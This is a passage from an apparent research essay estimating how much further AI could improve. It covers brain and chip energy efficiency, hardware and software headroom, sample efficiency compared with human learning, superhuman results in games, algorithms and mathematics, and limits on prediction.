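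The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about precision. Erasing eight bits at body temperature takes at least 0.15 eV, whereas Cannell's multiplication takes 10,000 eV, about 67,000 times as much. This difference removes nearly five of the six orders of magnitude in the middle of the table above.

### Thermodynamics and engineering

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of these energy expenditures. A machine may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but it can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It also doesn't have to multiply with noisy currents, since the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

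In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, such as the brain and the machines people know how to build. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) disputed the limit on wiring even for ordinary metal wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts is enough to send a readable signal down a wire. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary. Byrnes listed several devices that could bridge the two voltages, some of which work in laboratories, though he did not expect them in commercial chips soon. His account also explains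 why Cannell's figure matched real chips so well, since running a chip's wires at 500 millivolts produces losses of about that size whether or not a deeper limit exists.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a direct counterexample from a prize contest on Cannell's claims. A contestant calculated the losses in 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal. About 0.9 watts turns into heat, but the cable can carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is only about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of 10. A thick cable could not replace the wires on a chip, but a fundamental limit would have to apply to both.

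The efficiency of the synapse was harder to settle. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the thread that launched the contest, one commenter noted that each synaptic signal involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back. The commenter doubted that this could be close to the most efficient way to send a signal. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and updates it, and that artificial networks need around eight bits of precision to learn. The commenter was not satisfied, because this explains the 10,000 molecules only if the multiplication has to be analogue.

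The contest's judge had given a talk on Cannell's view and at first found DaemonicSigil's post unconvincing. He ended up much more sceptical of Cannell's view and thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid. He said he judged as a layman, but the cable and voltage arguments hold up regardless of his verdict. Cannell's case is best read as a claim about present engineering, where it is fairly strong because brains and chips both lose most of their energy in ways that nobody yet knows how to avoid at scale. It does not show what later engineers, human or artificial, could build.

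### Speed and size

Energy efficiency is only one way to compare a brain with a machine, because a brain could do as much computation per joule as physics allows and still be slow and small.

Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Cannell puts the maximum at about 1,000. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Chips switch around a billion times a second and send signals at about half the speed of light, so they are roughly a million times faster on both measures.

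Cannell argues that the brain runs slowly because running faster would take more power. He estimates that brain-like hardware using 10 watts at the brain's speed would need 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times as fast and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. An animal can't get that much power from food, but a data centre can buy it.

Faster operation also limits size. A nerve signal covers about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, roughly the time between a neuron's fastest pulses. At half the speed of light, a signal covers 150 kilometres in that time. With the same relative delay, a machine running 1,000 times as fast as the brain could be 150 metres across, and one running a million times as fast could be only 15 centimetres across.

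However, faster chips do not automatically make a brain-sized network run faster. In 2021 a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, could perform about as many operations per second as a brain, but Cannell estimated that it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network, so holding one would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies of the network at about the brain's speed, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times as fast.

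The brain's size is limited by the needs of an animal, because the skull has to pass through the birth canal and the body has to feed the brain and carry it around. Carlsmith adds that evolution had to grow the brain from within, encode it in a small genome and use slow, unreliable parts, and could never restart the design from scratch. Few of these constraints apply to a machine in a building, however much or little they explain where evolution stopped.

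Heat limits density too. If a brain kept its power but shrank to a tenth of its width, each square centimetre of surface would have to shed 100 times as much heat. Cannell thinks this is partly why the brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than it strictly needs to be. Warm blood cools the brain, but Byrnes points out that an artificial system could use liquid at 1°C.

Byrnes also doubted that energy efficiency matters much for AI. A server that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour to run, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Cannell countered that all the power the world produces would run only 250 million such machines, but he agreed that GPUs would run out long before electricity did.

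### How far chips could improve

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much hardware can still improve. Forethought calls it a rough note.

1. At room temperature, one joule pays for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule therefore pays for at most 3 × 10^19 operations.
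3. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 operations per joule.
4. The limit is therefore about 3 million times as high, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Newer chips hardly change the result. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs and a peak of 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second in training. At 100 million joules per second, that is 7 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 1.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation. This includes the power used by the whole site, not just the chips. The headroom is then a factor of 4.3 million, or 6.6 orders of magnitude.

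The second step matters much more, since it assumes an almost perfect multiplier. Less ideal assumptions bring the limit down quickly.

| Assumption | Operations per joule | Improvement on the Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation at Landauer's minimum | 3 × 10^19 | 4.3 million times |
| 512 erasures at Landauer's minimum | 6 × 10^17 | 84,000 times |
| 512 erasures at 1 eV each, for reliability | 10^16 | 1,700 times |

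The last row is not far above what researchers expect current technology to reach. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, can reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time, and is the source of Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude. The Rubin site performs 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule in training, so the estimated maximum is about 300 times higher. The gap is somewhat smaller for the chips alone.

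At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about seven times the Rubin site's 8-bit figure. If 10^13 operations a second are enough to match the brain, the site is 14 times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10^17, the brain is about 700 times as efficient as the site. At the central estimate, CMOS chips could eventually perform nearly 100 times as many operations per joule as the brain.

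Reversible computing could in principle go past Landauer's limit. Michael Frank, who works on it, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. This makes it hard to tell how much of the lack of progress is due to physics rather than neglect.

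### More energy, and the time it takes to build

Computing power can also grow by using more energy. Forethought estimated that AI chips consumed 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips about 300,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's whole output would add another nine. Including the six from chips, the total is 11 orders of magnitude with solar power on Earth and 20 with the sun's whole output.

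Using this headroom would take time. A better training method can run on existing chips straight away, but a better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take about 45. Power supply has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If AI's total power use grew at that rate, it would take 15 years to grow by the five orders of magnitude available on Earth. AI could shorten these times by speeding up research and construction, but factories and power stations would still take time to build.

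How much hardware can still improve therefore affects how far a takeoff could go much more than how fast it begins. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress speeds up without any new chips.

The same point weakens Cannell's argument for a slow takeoff. An efficient brain would delay AI only if developers had to match its efficiency, and they can use more power instead. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the Rubin site performs as many operations as 700,000 brains, using about 140 watts for each. Its memory is more limited, at 12 petabytes, or about 10^17 bits. Cannell assumes a brain-sized network needs 10^15 bits, so the site could hold only about 100 different networks of that size, though it could run thousands of copies of each. Whether hardware like this is enough for a rapid takeoff depends mostly on the software, particularly on how much computing a system needs to learn what a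 person learns.

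## How much more efficient learning could be than human learning

Software headroom is the extra ability that better software could get from the same computing power. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparing AI with a person's lifetime of learning. In their estimate, an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers would learn 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, and the effective limit is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. Together, these ranges give 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of headroom.

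These figures measure training efficiency, or how much ability each operation of training produces. A gain of one order of magnitude means that a training run produces the ability that used to take ten times as much computing. Davidson and Houlden think there is a much closer limit on how far developers could reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computing GPT-4 uses to produce one piece of a word.

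### The gap between AI and human learning

The estimate of the gap has four steps.

1. A brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central figure. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.
2. Developers train the first AI that can automate AI research with 10^28 operations. This is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade.
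3. Once trained, this AI does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain.
4. The AI therefore needs 10,000 times as much training as a person to reach the same ability, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

The third step is an assumption, chosen to fit the scenario of 30 AI systems for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. A company that trained and ran the AI on the same chips might have 10^21 operations a second, enough for a million brains. If it employed 1,000 researchers, that would be 1,000 brains per researcher, close to the 900 (30 × 30) in the scenario.

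Davidson and Houlden widen the estimate of the gap to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and the AI. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, is wide enough by itself to produce that spread. The estimate depends just as much on the size of the training run, and the whole range would fall by one order of magnitude if 10^27 operations were enough to automate AI research.

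### Seven gains beyond human learning

Davidson and Houlden then list the ways in which training could become more efficient than human learning.

| Source of gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | People don't live long enough to make full use of 10^14 synapses |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused study of the field, and much of life on other things |
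| Better data | 3 to 300 | AI could prepare clearer lessons, and demonstrate superhuman performance |
| Fewer biological constraints | 3 to 100 | Signals in the brain are slow, its parts can't share connection strengths, and a synapse learns only from its surroundings |
| Combining the best human variations | 3 to 10 | People differ greatly in ability, and no one has all the helpful genes |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only about 10^9 bits of instructions |
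| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | Copies of an AI could exchange their internal states, which is faster and more exact than language |

Only some of these ranges come from a calculation. The one for human variation starts from a guess that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take a little over three doublings, or about ten times as much computation.

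Multiplying the lower ends gives 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, which is about four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper ends gives 100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10, or 9 × 10^13, which is about 14 orders. The paper limits the top of the range to 10 orders because the full product seemed extremely high and some gains had probably been counted twice. It originally gave the full product as 12 orders. Davidson corrected this to 14 after a reader added up the factors, but kept the limit at 10, so the limit is a judgement and doesn't follow from the list.

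The seven factors are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of being between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude, with its middle near 9. The middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is 7, so their cut removes the improbable extreme but also lowers the central estimate about a hundredfold. Lowering the central estimate that much is reasonable only if the factors overlap a good deal.

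### Whether the brain is undertrained

The largest factor comes from a rule for language models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained models of many sizes, the best known of them called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula to their errors:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. For a fixed amount of computing, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss.

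Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume it receives one data point a second for 30 years, or 10^9 in all. Under the rule, a network that size needs 2 × 10^15 data points, two million times as many. According to the formula, the shortage of data accounts for almost all of the brain's avoidable loss, and a far smaller network could do equally well with a little more data and much less computing. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that this would reduce the computing by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

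Taken literally, though, the formula gives an absurd result. With the constants from the DeepMind paper, it implies that a network with about 250 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens, would match the brain. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had six times as many parameters and fell far short of a person's general ability. So the brain must either take in more than one data point a second or learn more from each than a language model does.

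The rate of one data point a second is doubtful. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sight and other senses count. At 100 billion tokens, with the brain's lifetime computing still at 10^24 operations, the formula's saving falls from a factor of nearly 100,000 to a factor of roughly 10.

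The brain's surplus of synapses may also have a use. Gwern (2024) proposes in a speculative essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, that a network with far more parameters than it seems to need can, with the right training, reach solutions that truly generalise. If so, a smaller network with the same loss might lack some of the brain's abilities. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio of data to size could be completely different for a brain.

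They still think it very plausible that the brain is undertrained to some degree, because a short life limits how much anyone can learn. That argument supports a modest factor much better than a factor of 100,000. If the factor is only 10, the product of the upper ends drops from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, which is the limit they set for other reasons.

### Overlap, precedent and guesswork

Some of the other factors are hard to separate. More relevant data and better data both amount to a better course of study, and a brain free of biological constraints would presumably also use better learning rules. Better coordination is a different kind of gain because it increases what a team can do, not how much each system learns.

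Current AI is already free of some of the brain's constraints. It reuses the same parameters in many places and adjusts its whole network at once. But Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person does. If they are right, these advantages alone are not enough to match the efficiency of human learning.

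There is no clear historical precedent for gains of this size. The largest gain Epoch AI reported was two orders of magnitude in three years, for models that match GPT-2. Davidson later agreed that this is weaker evidence against a high limit than it looks, because it measures reductions in the computing needed to reach a fixed ability. The limit concerns how much more ability a fixed amount of computing could produce, and he knew of no data on that. A reader suggested transistors as a precedent, since their cost fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this was a good example but noted that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced.

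The paper calls the distance to the effective limit its most uncertain parameter. To estimate the less concrete factors, Davidson asked various people how large the gains might be and had others review the answers. The reader who had called the limit close to a pure guess also worried that the paper's formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson had already conceded that the range should be wider. He replied that anyone can check the reasoning behind several of the numbers, including those for the gap between AI and human learning and for the undertrained brain. The estimate for the undertrained brain is a poor example, because its range covers four orders of magnitude and its upper end depends on applying a language-model formula to neurons.

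Forethought's estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude for software builds on Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10, so it is not independent support for that range. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10^29 operations, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. Adding those five orders to Davidson and Houlden's range gives 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the middle.

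### How much data people and machines need

Researchers can measure sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs, more directly than they can measure distant limits. It differs from training efficiency, which counts operations. A brain could be excellent at learning from few examples and still use more computation than necessary on each one. The argument that the brain is undertrained implies that it does both.

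Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 50,000 and about a million times as many. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude for earlier models such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla. The gap has grown by this measure because developers kept adding data.

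The gap in computing is much smaller than the gap in data because models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training on fifty trillion tokens would therefore take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, about 1,500 times the central estimate for a human lifetime. This stage of training probably takes fewer operations than that, since many models use only some of their parameters on each token, but later stages add more.

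Children also learn more than models do from similar amounts of language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. After 10 million words, the models did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. The models' accuracy levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by about age six.

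One reason may be that children get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise as a power of the child's age. If every word a child hears counted equally, that power would be 1, so doubling the age would double the odds. He estimated powers between 10.6 and 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

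Frank then trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their power stayed close to 1. Part of the difference may come from a toddler's maturing memory, processing speed and control of speech rather than from learning methods. But children also use the words they know to work out new ones, and Frank doubts that standard language model training has an equivalent.

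### Whether the comparison is fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 17 years learning how objects and people move. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which disguising the objects in a simple video game raised the time people took to finish it from under 2 minutes to over 20, because they could no longer tell ladders from walls or enemies from scenery.

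The post also counts what children see, and estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12, some 15 times the information in the largest text collections used for open models. This is a weaker argument. Byrnes replied that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

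Byrnes also rejected the driving example as a defence of current methods, because no known algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, but expected them to need more computing power.

Patel makes a similar point about skills models learn late in training. By then a model has read far more than any person, yet teaching it each new professional skill can still require hundreds of experts to write examples and mark answers. The model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. Differences in early experience don't easily explain this.

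### Using more computing to save data

Developers have had little reason to economise on data while the internet supplied plenty of it, but recent experiments show that they could. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data by repeating the data, limiting how closely the models could fit it, and combining several larger models. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion.

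Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to show that making models larger can't close the gap in data efficiency between models and people. When a model's size and data are optimally balanced, limited data causes roughly half of the avoidable loss and limited size causes the rest. With unlimited parameters, the model could reach the same loss with about a tenth of the data. The gap with people is thousands of times larger than that tenfold saving, so it must come mostly from how people learn or what they start with.

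Changes in method look more promising. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) notes that in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, the best gains came from new architectures and training objectives. A system can also practise in its own simulation of a task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of an Atari game and uses it to plan ahead. After two hours of play, it beat the human baseline in 15 of 26 games. It failed badly in games that reward long exploration, scoring 100 in one where people score about 70,000.

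Most of these methods use extra computation to get more from each example. They help when data is scarce, but do not raise training efficiency in Davidson and Houlden's sense and may lower it. A few methods save both data and computation. In one experiment cited in the same post, models that first practised on artificial grid patterns learned language about 1.5 times as fast. The post predicts that such easy gains will run out. If so, machines could learn from as few examples as people do while most of the software headroom remained unused.

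### Learning an unfamiliar task

A model that has finished training can learn new tasks from far less data, and here the gap has closed quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. It measures sample efficiency directly because it scores players on how many actions they need compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

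About six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. Astra did this using software that preserved its reasoning between moves. When it had to rely on its own written notes, its best score fell from 99.9% to 62.7%. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. It also stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

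The result shows that Astra needed few actions, but it doesn't measure how much computing Astra used. The test that produced the comparison cost about $17,000. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Improvement with practice is a harder test, because a player has to carry lessons from one game to the next. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026) summarises an August study in which 32 students and four AI agents designed to improve themselves played three competitive games repeatedly. Most of the students learned to look beyond the immediate gain, while the agents improved only briefly. The study concluded that the agents could reflect on their mistakes but could not use those reflections to make lasting changes in how they played. Later models have done better. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports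 that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games in Epoch AI's board game test, and that they improved almost as much as people.

Systems that start from nothing still need enormous amounts of practice. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes a program that beat a four-time world champion at the board game after playing 163 million games against itself. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need about 310 years to play that many.

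## How far above the best people performance can go, task by task

Many game programs had beaten champions before the recent Stratego program did, and they show how much room there was above the champions' level. The room depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can already avoid losing, so there is no room for better play. Chess and Go must also have perfect strategies, because they are finite games without chance or hidden information, but nobody knows what those strategies are or how far the best players fall short of them.

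### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2013 chess programs were far stronger than any person. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a study for METR, tracks the progress of the open-source chess program Stockfish since then. Testers play every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so faster chips can't explain any of the gain. Between 2013 and 2026 Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points, all of them above the level of the human champion, at a fairly steady rate of around 50 a year. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the 2026 version should score about 98% against the 2013 version. We can't tell from this how much room is left, because nobody has a perfect player to test Stockfish against.

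Go programs passed people more abruptly. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. After centuries of serious play, people evidently still had a great deal to discover about the game.

### Algorithms with a proven limit

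In computer science, researchers can sometimes prove exactly how much room for improvement is left. They describe an algorithm's running time or memory use by how it grows with n, the size of the input, and usually leave out constant factors.

Every mobile phone and MRI scanner uses the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from 1965 and takes about n log n operations for n samples. Many researchers thought this was the best possible. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer (Maier, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, 2026). The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this problem, and counts each gate as one operation. A gate takes two numbers already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results.

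The square root comes from a shortcut for computing the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. The transform is a product of about log n simple operators. If a circuit handles many inputs together, a polynomial gives almost all the results exactly, and its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operators. The circuit evaluates the polynomial and then corrects the few results it gets wrong, whose positions are known in advance.

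For n = 2^30, or about a billion samples, the logarithm (to base 2) is 30:

n log n ÷ n√(log n) = 30 ÷ √30 ≈ 5.5

Ignoring constants, the 1965 method needs about 5.5 times as much computation as the best possible circuit, and no system, however intelligent, can beat that circuit in this model. The ratio grows very slowly with the length of the signal. For 10^80 samples, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it would be only about 16.

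Even the factor of 5.5 is unlikely to appear in everyday software, because the model allows constants of any size and leaves out the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in real programs. Maier expects practical programs to keep using the old method.

Matrix multiplication may now have a proven limit too. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 operations. Human researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected it to eventually reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved the following month that it can go no lower.

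The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the minimum is 500 million. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications, so no method can reduce that number by more than a factor of 2,000.

Few experts had expected such a proof so soon. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had thought that proving an exponent above 2 is necessary would be almost as hard as settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He now expects a proof that P ≠ NP before long (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

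### Breakthroughs with small gains

A result can transform a theory and still save almost no work. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and a large body of theory rested on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, the saving is a factor of

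(10^9)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

or less than 2%, again ignoring constants. Earlier human methods had saved powers of log n, and since log n is already about 30 at this size, they may well save more in practice.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomised method for 3SUM with real numbers that takes about n^1.998 steps on average, or about 4% fewer than n^2 for a billion numbers. Nobody has shown how much further the exponent can fall, whereas the Fourier result comes with a limit.

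The history of the result is better evidence of headroom than the 2% is. Claude found the method by altering a 1982 algorithm to skip every operation that doesn't contribute to a wanted part of the answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, and failed. They then simplified and strengthened Claude's version. So known techniques could have produced a solution for about four decades, in a field where many able people were looking for one.

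In *What AI math is like* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes most of the algorithms AI has recently discovered as "galactic", meaning their constant factors are so large that the algorithms bring no benefit at any practical size. For example, OpenAI's method for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps saves work only by carrying out an enormous batch of high-dimensional transforms together. Such results show that an AI can be far ahead of people on the theoretical question while hardly improving the software anyone runs. They don't rule out large practical gains, because a formula that ignores constants doesn't show how far the constants could be reduced.

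### Questions people had not answered

Mathematics has no scale like Elo, but famous open problems give a rough test of how much was beyond the best people's reach. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would tightly bound the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number, stood open for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. A shorter proof may exist, but the length of this one was enough to put it out of human reach.

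Length was not always the obstacle. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that nothing could do substantially better, and most mathematicians agreed for decades. In 2026 OpenAI disproved the conjecture with a construction that gives more pairs than the grid for infinitely many values of n. The belief that the grid was best may have discouraged people from looking for something better.

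Problems that people have already solved are less useful for measuring how far AI can surpass people, but they allow comparisons of speed and cost. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to work on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven for $36. The explanations were often poor, even where the mathematics was correct.

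Individual successes don't show whether discovery as a whole has sped up. Cunningham and Rush looked for a change of pace in public records up to August 2026, and the results differed greatly by field. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those 39. Programmers had examined this code for years, so they must have missed many flaws that a more capable or more patient reader could find. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though the evidence was weaker. But Cunningham and Rush saw no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms.

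One of those seven series was the exponent of matrix multiplication. Six improvements since 2010, all proved by people, had lowered it by a total of only 0.0024. Within two months of the study, OpenAI lowered it by another 0.12, about fifty times as much. Human methods had stalled well above the exponent's limit, although a reader of the August data could easily have concluded that they were close to it.

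Slow progress is therefore weak evidence of little headroom. Cunningham and Rush suggest other reasons why some fields moved faster. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, some problems may suit language models better, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

### Limits on prediction

Proofs and chess games have fixed rules, and all the information needed is available from the start. Many other tasks depend on predicting the world, and the difficulty of prediction limits how well they can be done.

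In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If meteorologists halve the error in their initial measurements, they can forecast two days further ahead. If they make that error a thousand times smaller, they gain only 20 days.

Noise limits prediction even over short periods, because no amount of thought can predict a fair coin toss. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which in its original form runs from 0 (perfect foresight) to 2 (worst). Always answering "50%" scores 0.5. If an event has probability p given everything anyone could know about it, no forecaster, however intelligent, can average better than 2p(1 − p). When p is 90%, that limit is 0.18.

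Some processes may also be computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome can only be learned by working through every step. A machine can't predict the outcome of such a process any sooner than it can simulate it. It is hard to know which processes are irreducible. Computer scientists wrongly believed, for good reasons, that the 3SUM problem had no real shortcut.

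The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits of this kind also limit intelligence. Good decisions depend on predictions, which become less certain the further ahead one looks. An exact simulation becomes exponentially more complex, and simplifying it adds errors. Past a certain horizon, more computing power no longer helps, so extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit. Monica Anderson made a similar argument from the world's unpredictability in 2010.

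Kaj Sotala, who discussed both in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepted that the limits are real, but replied that this doesn't mean people are anywhere near them or that a machine would take long to pass the human level. His main evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. A year later, the superforecasters' score was 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

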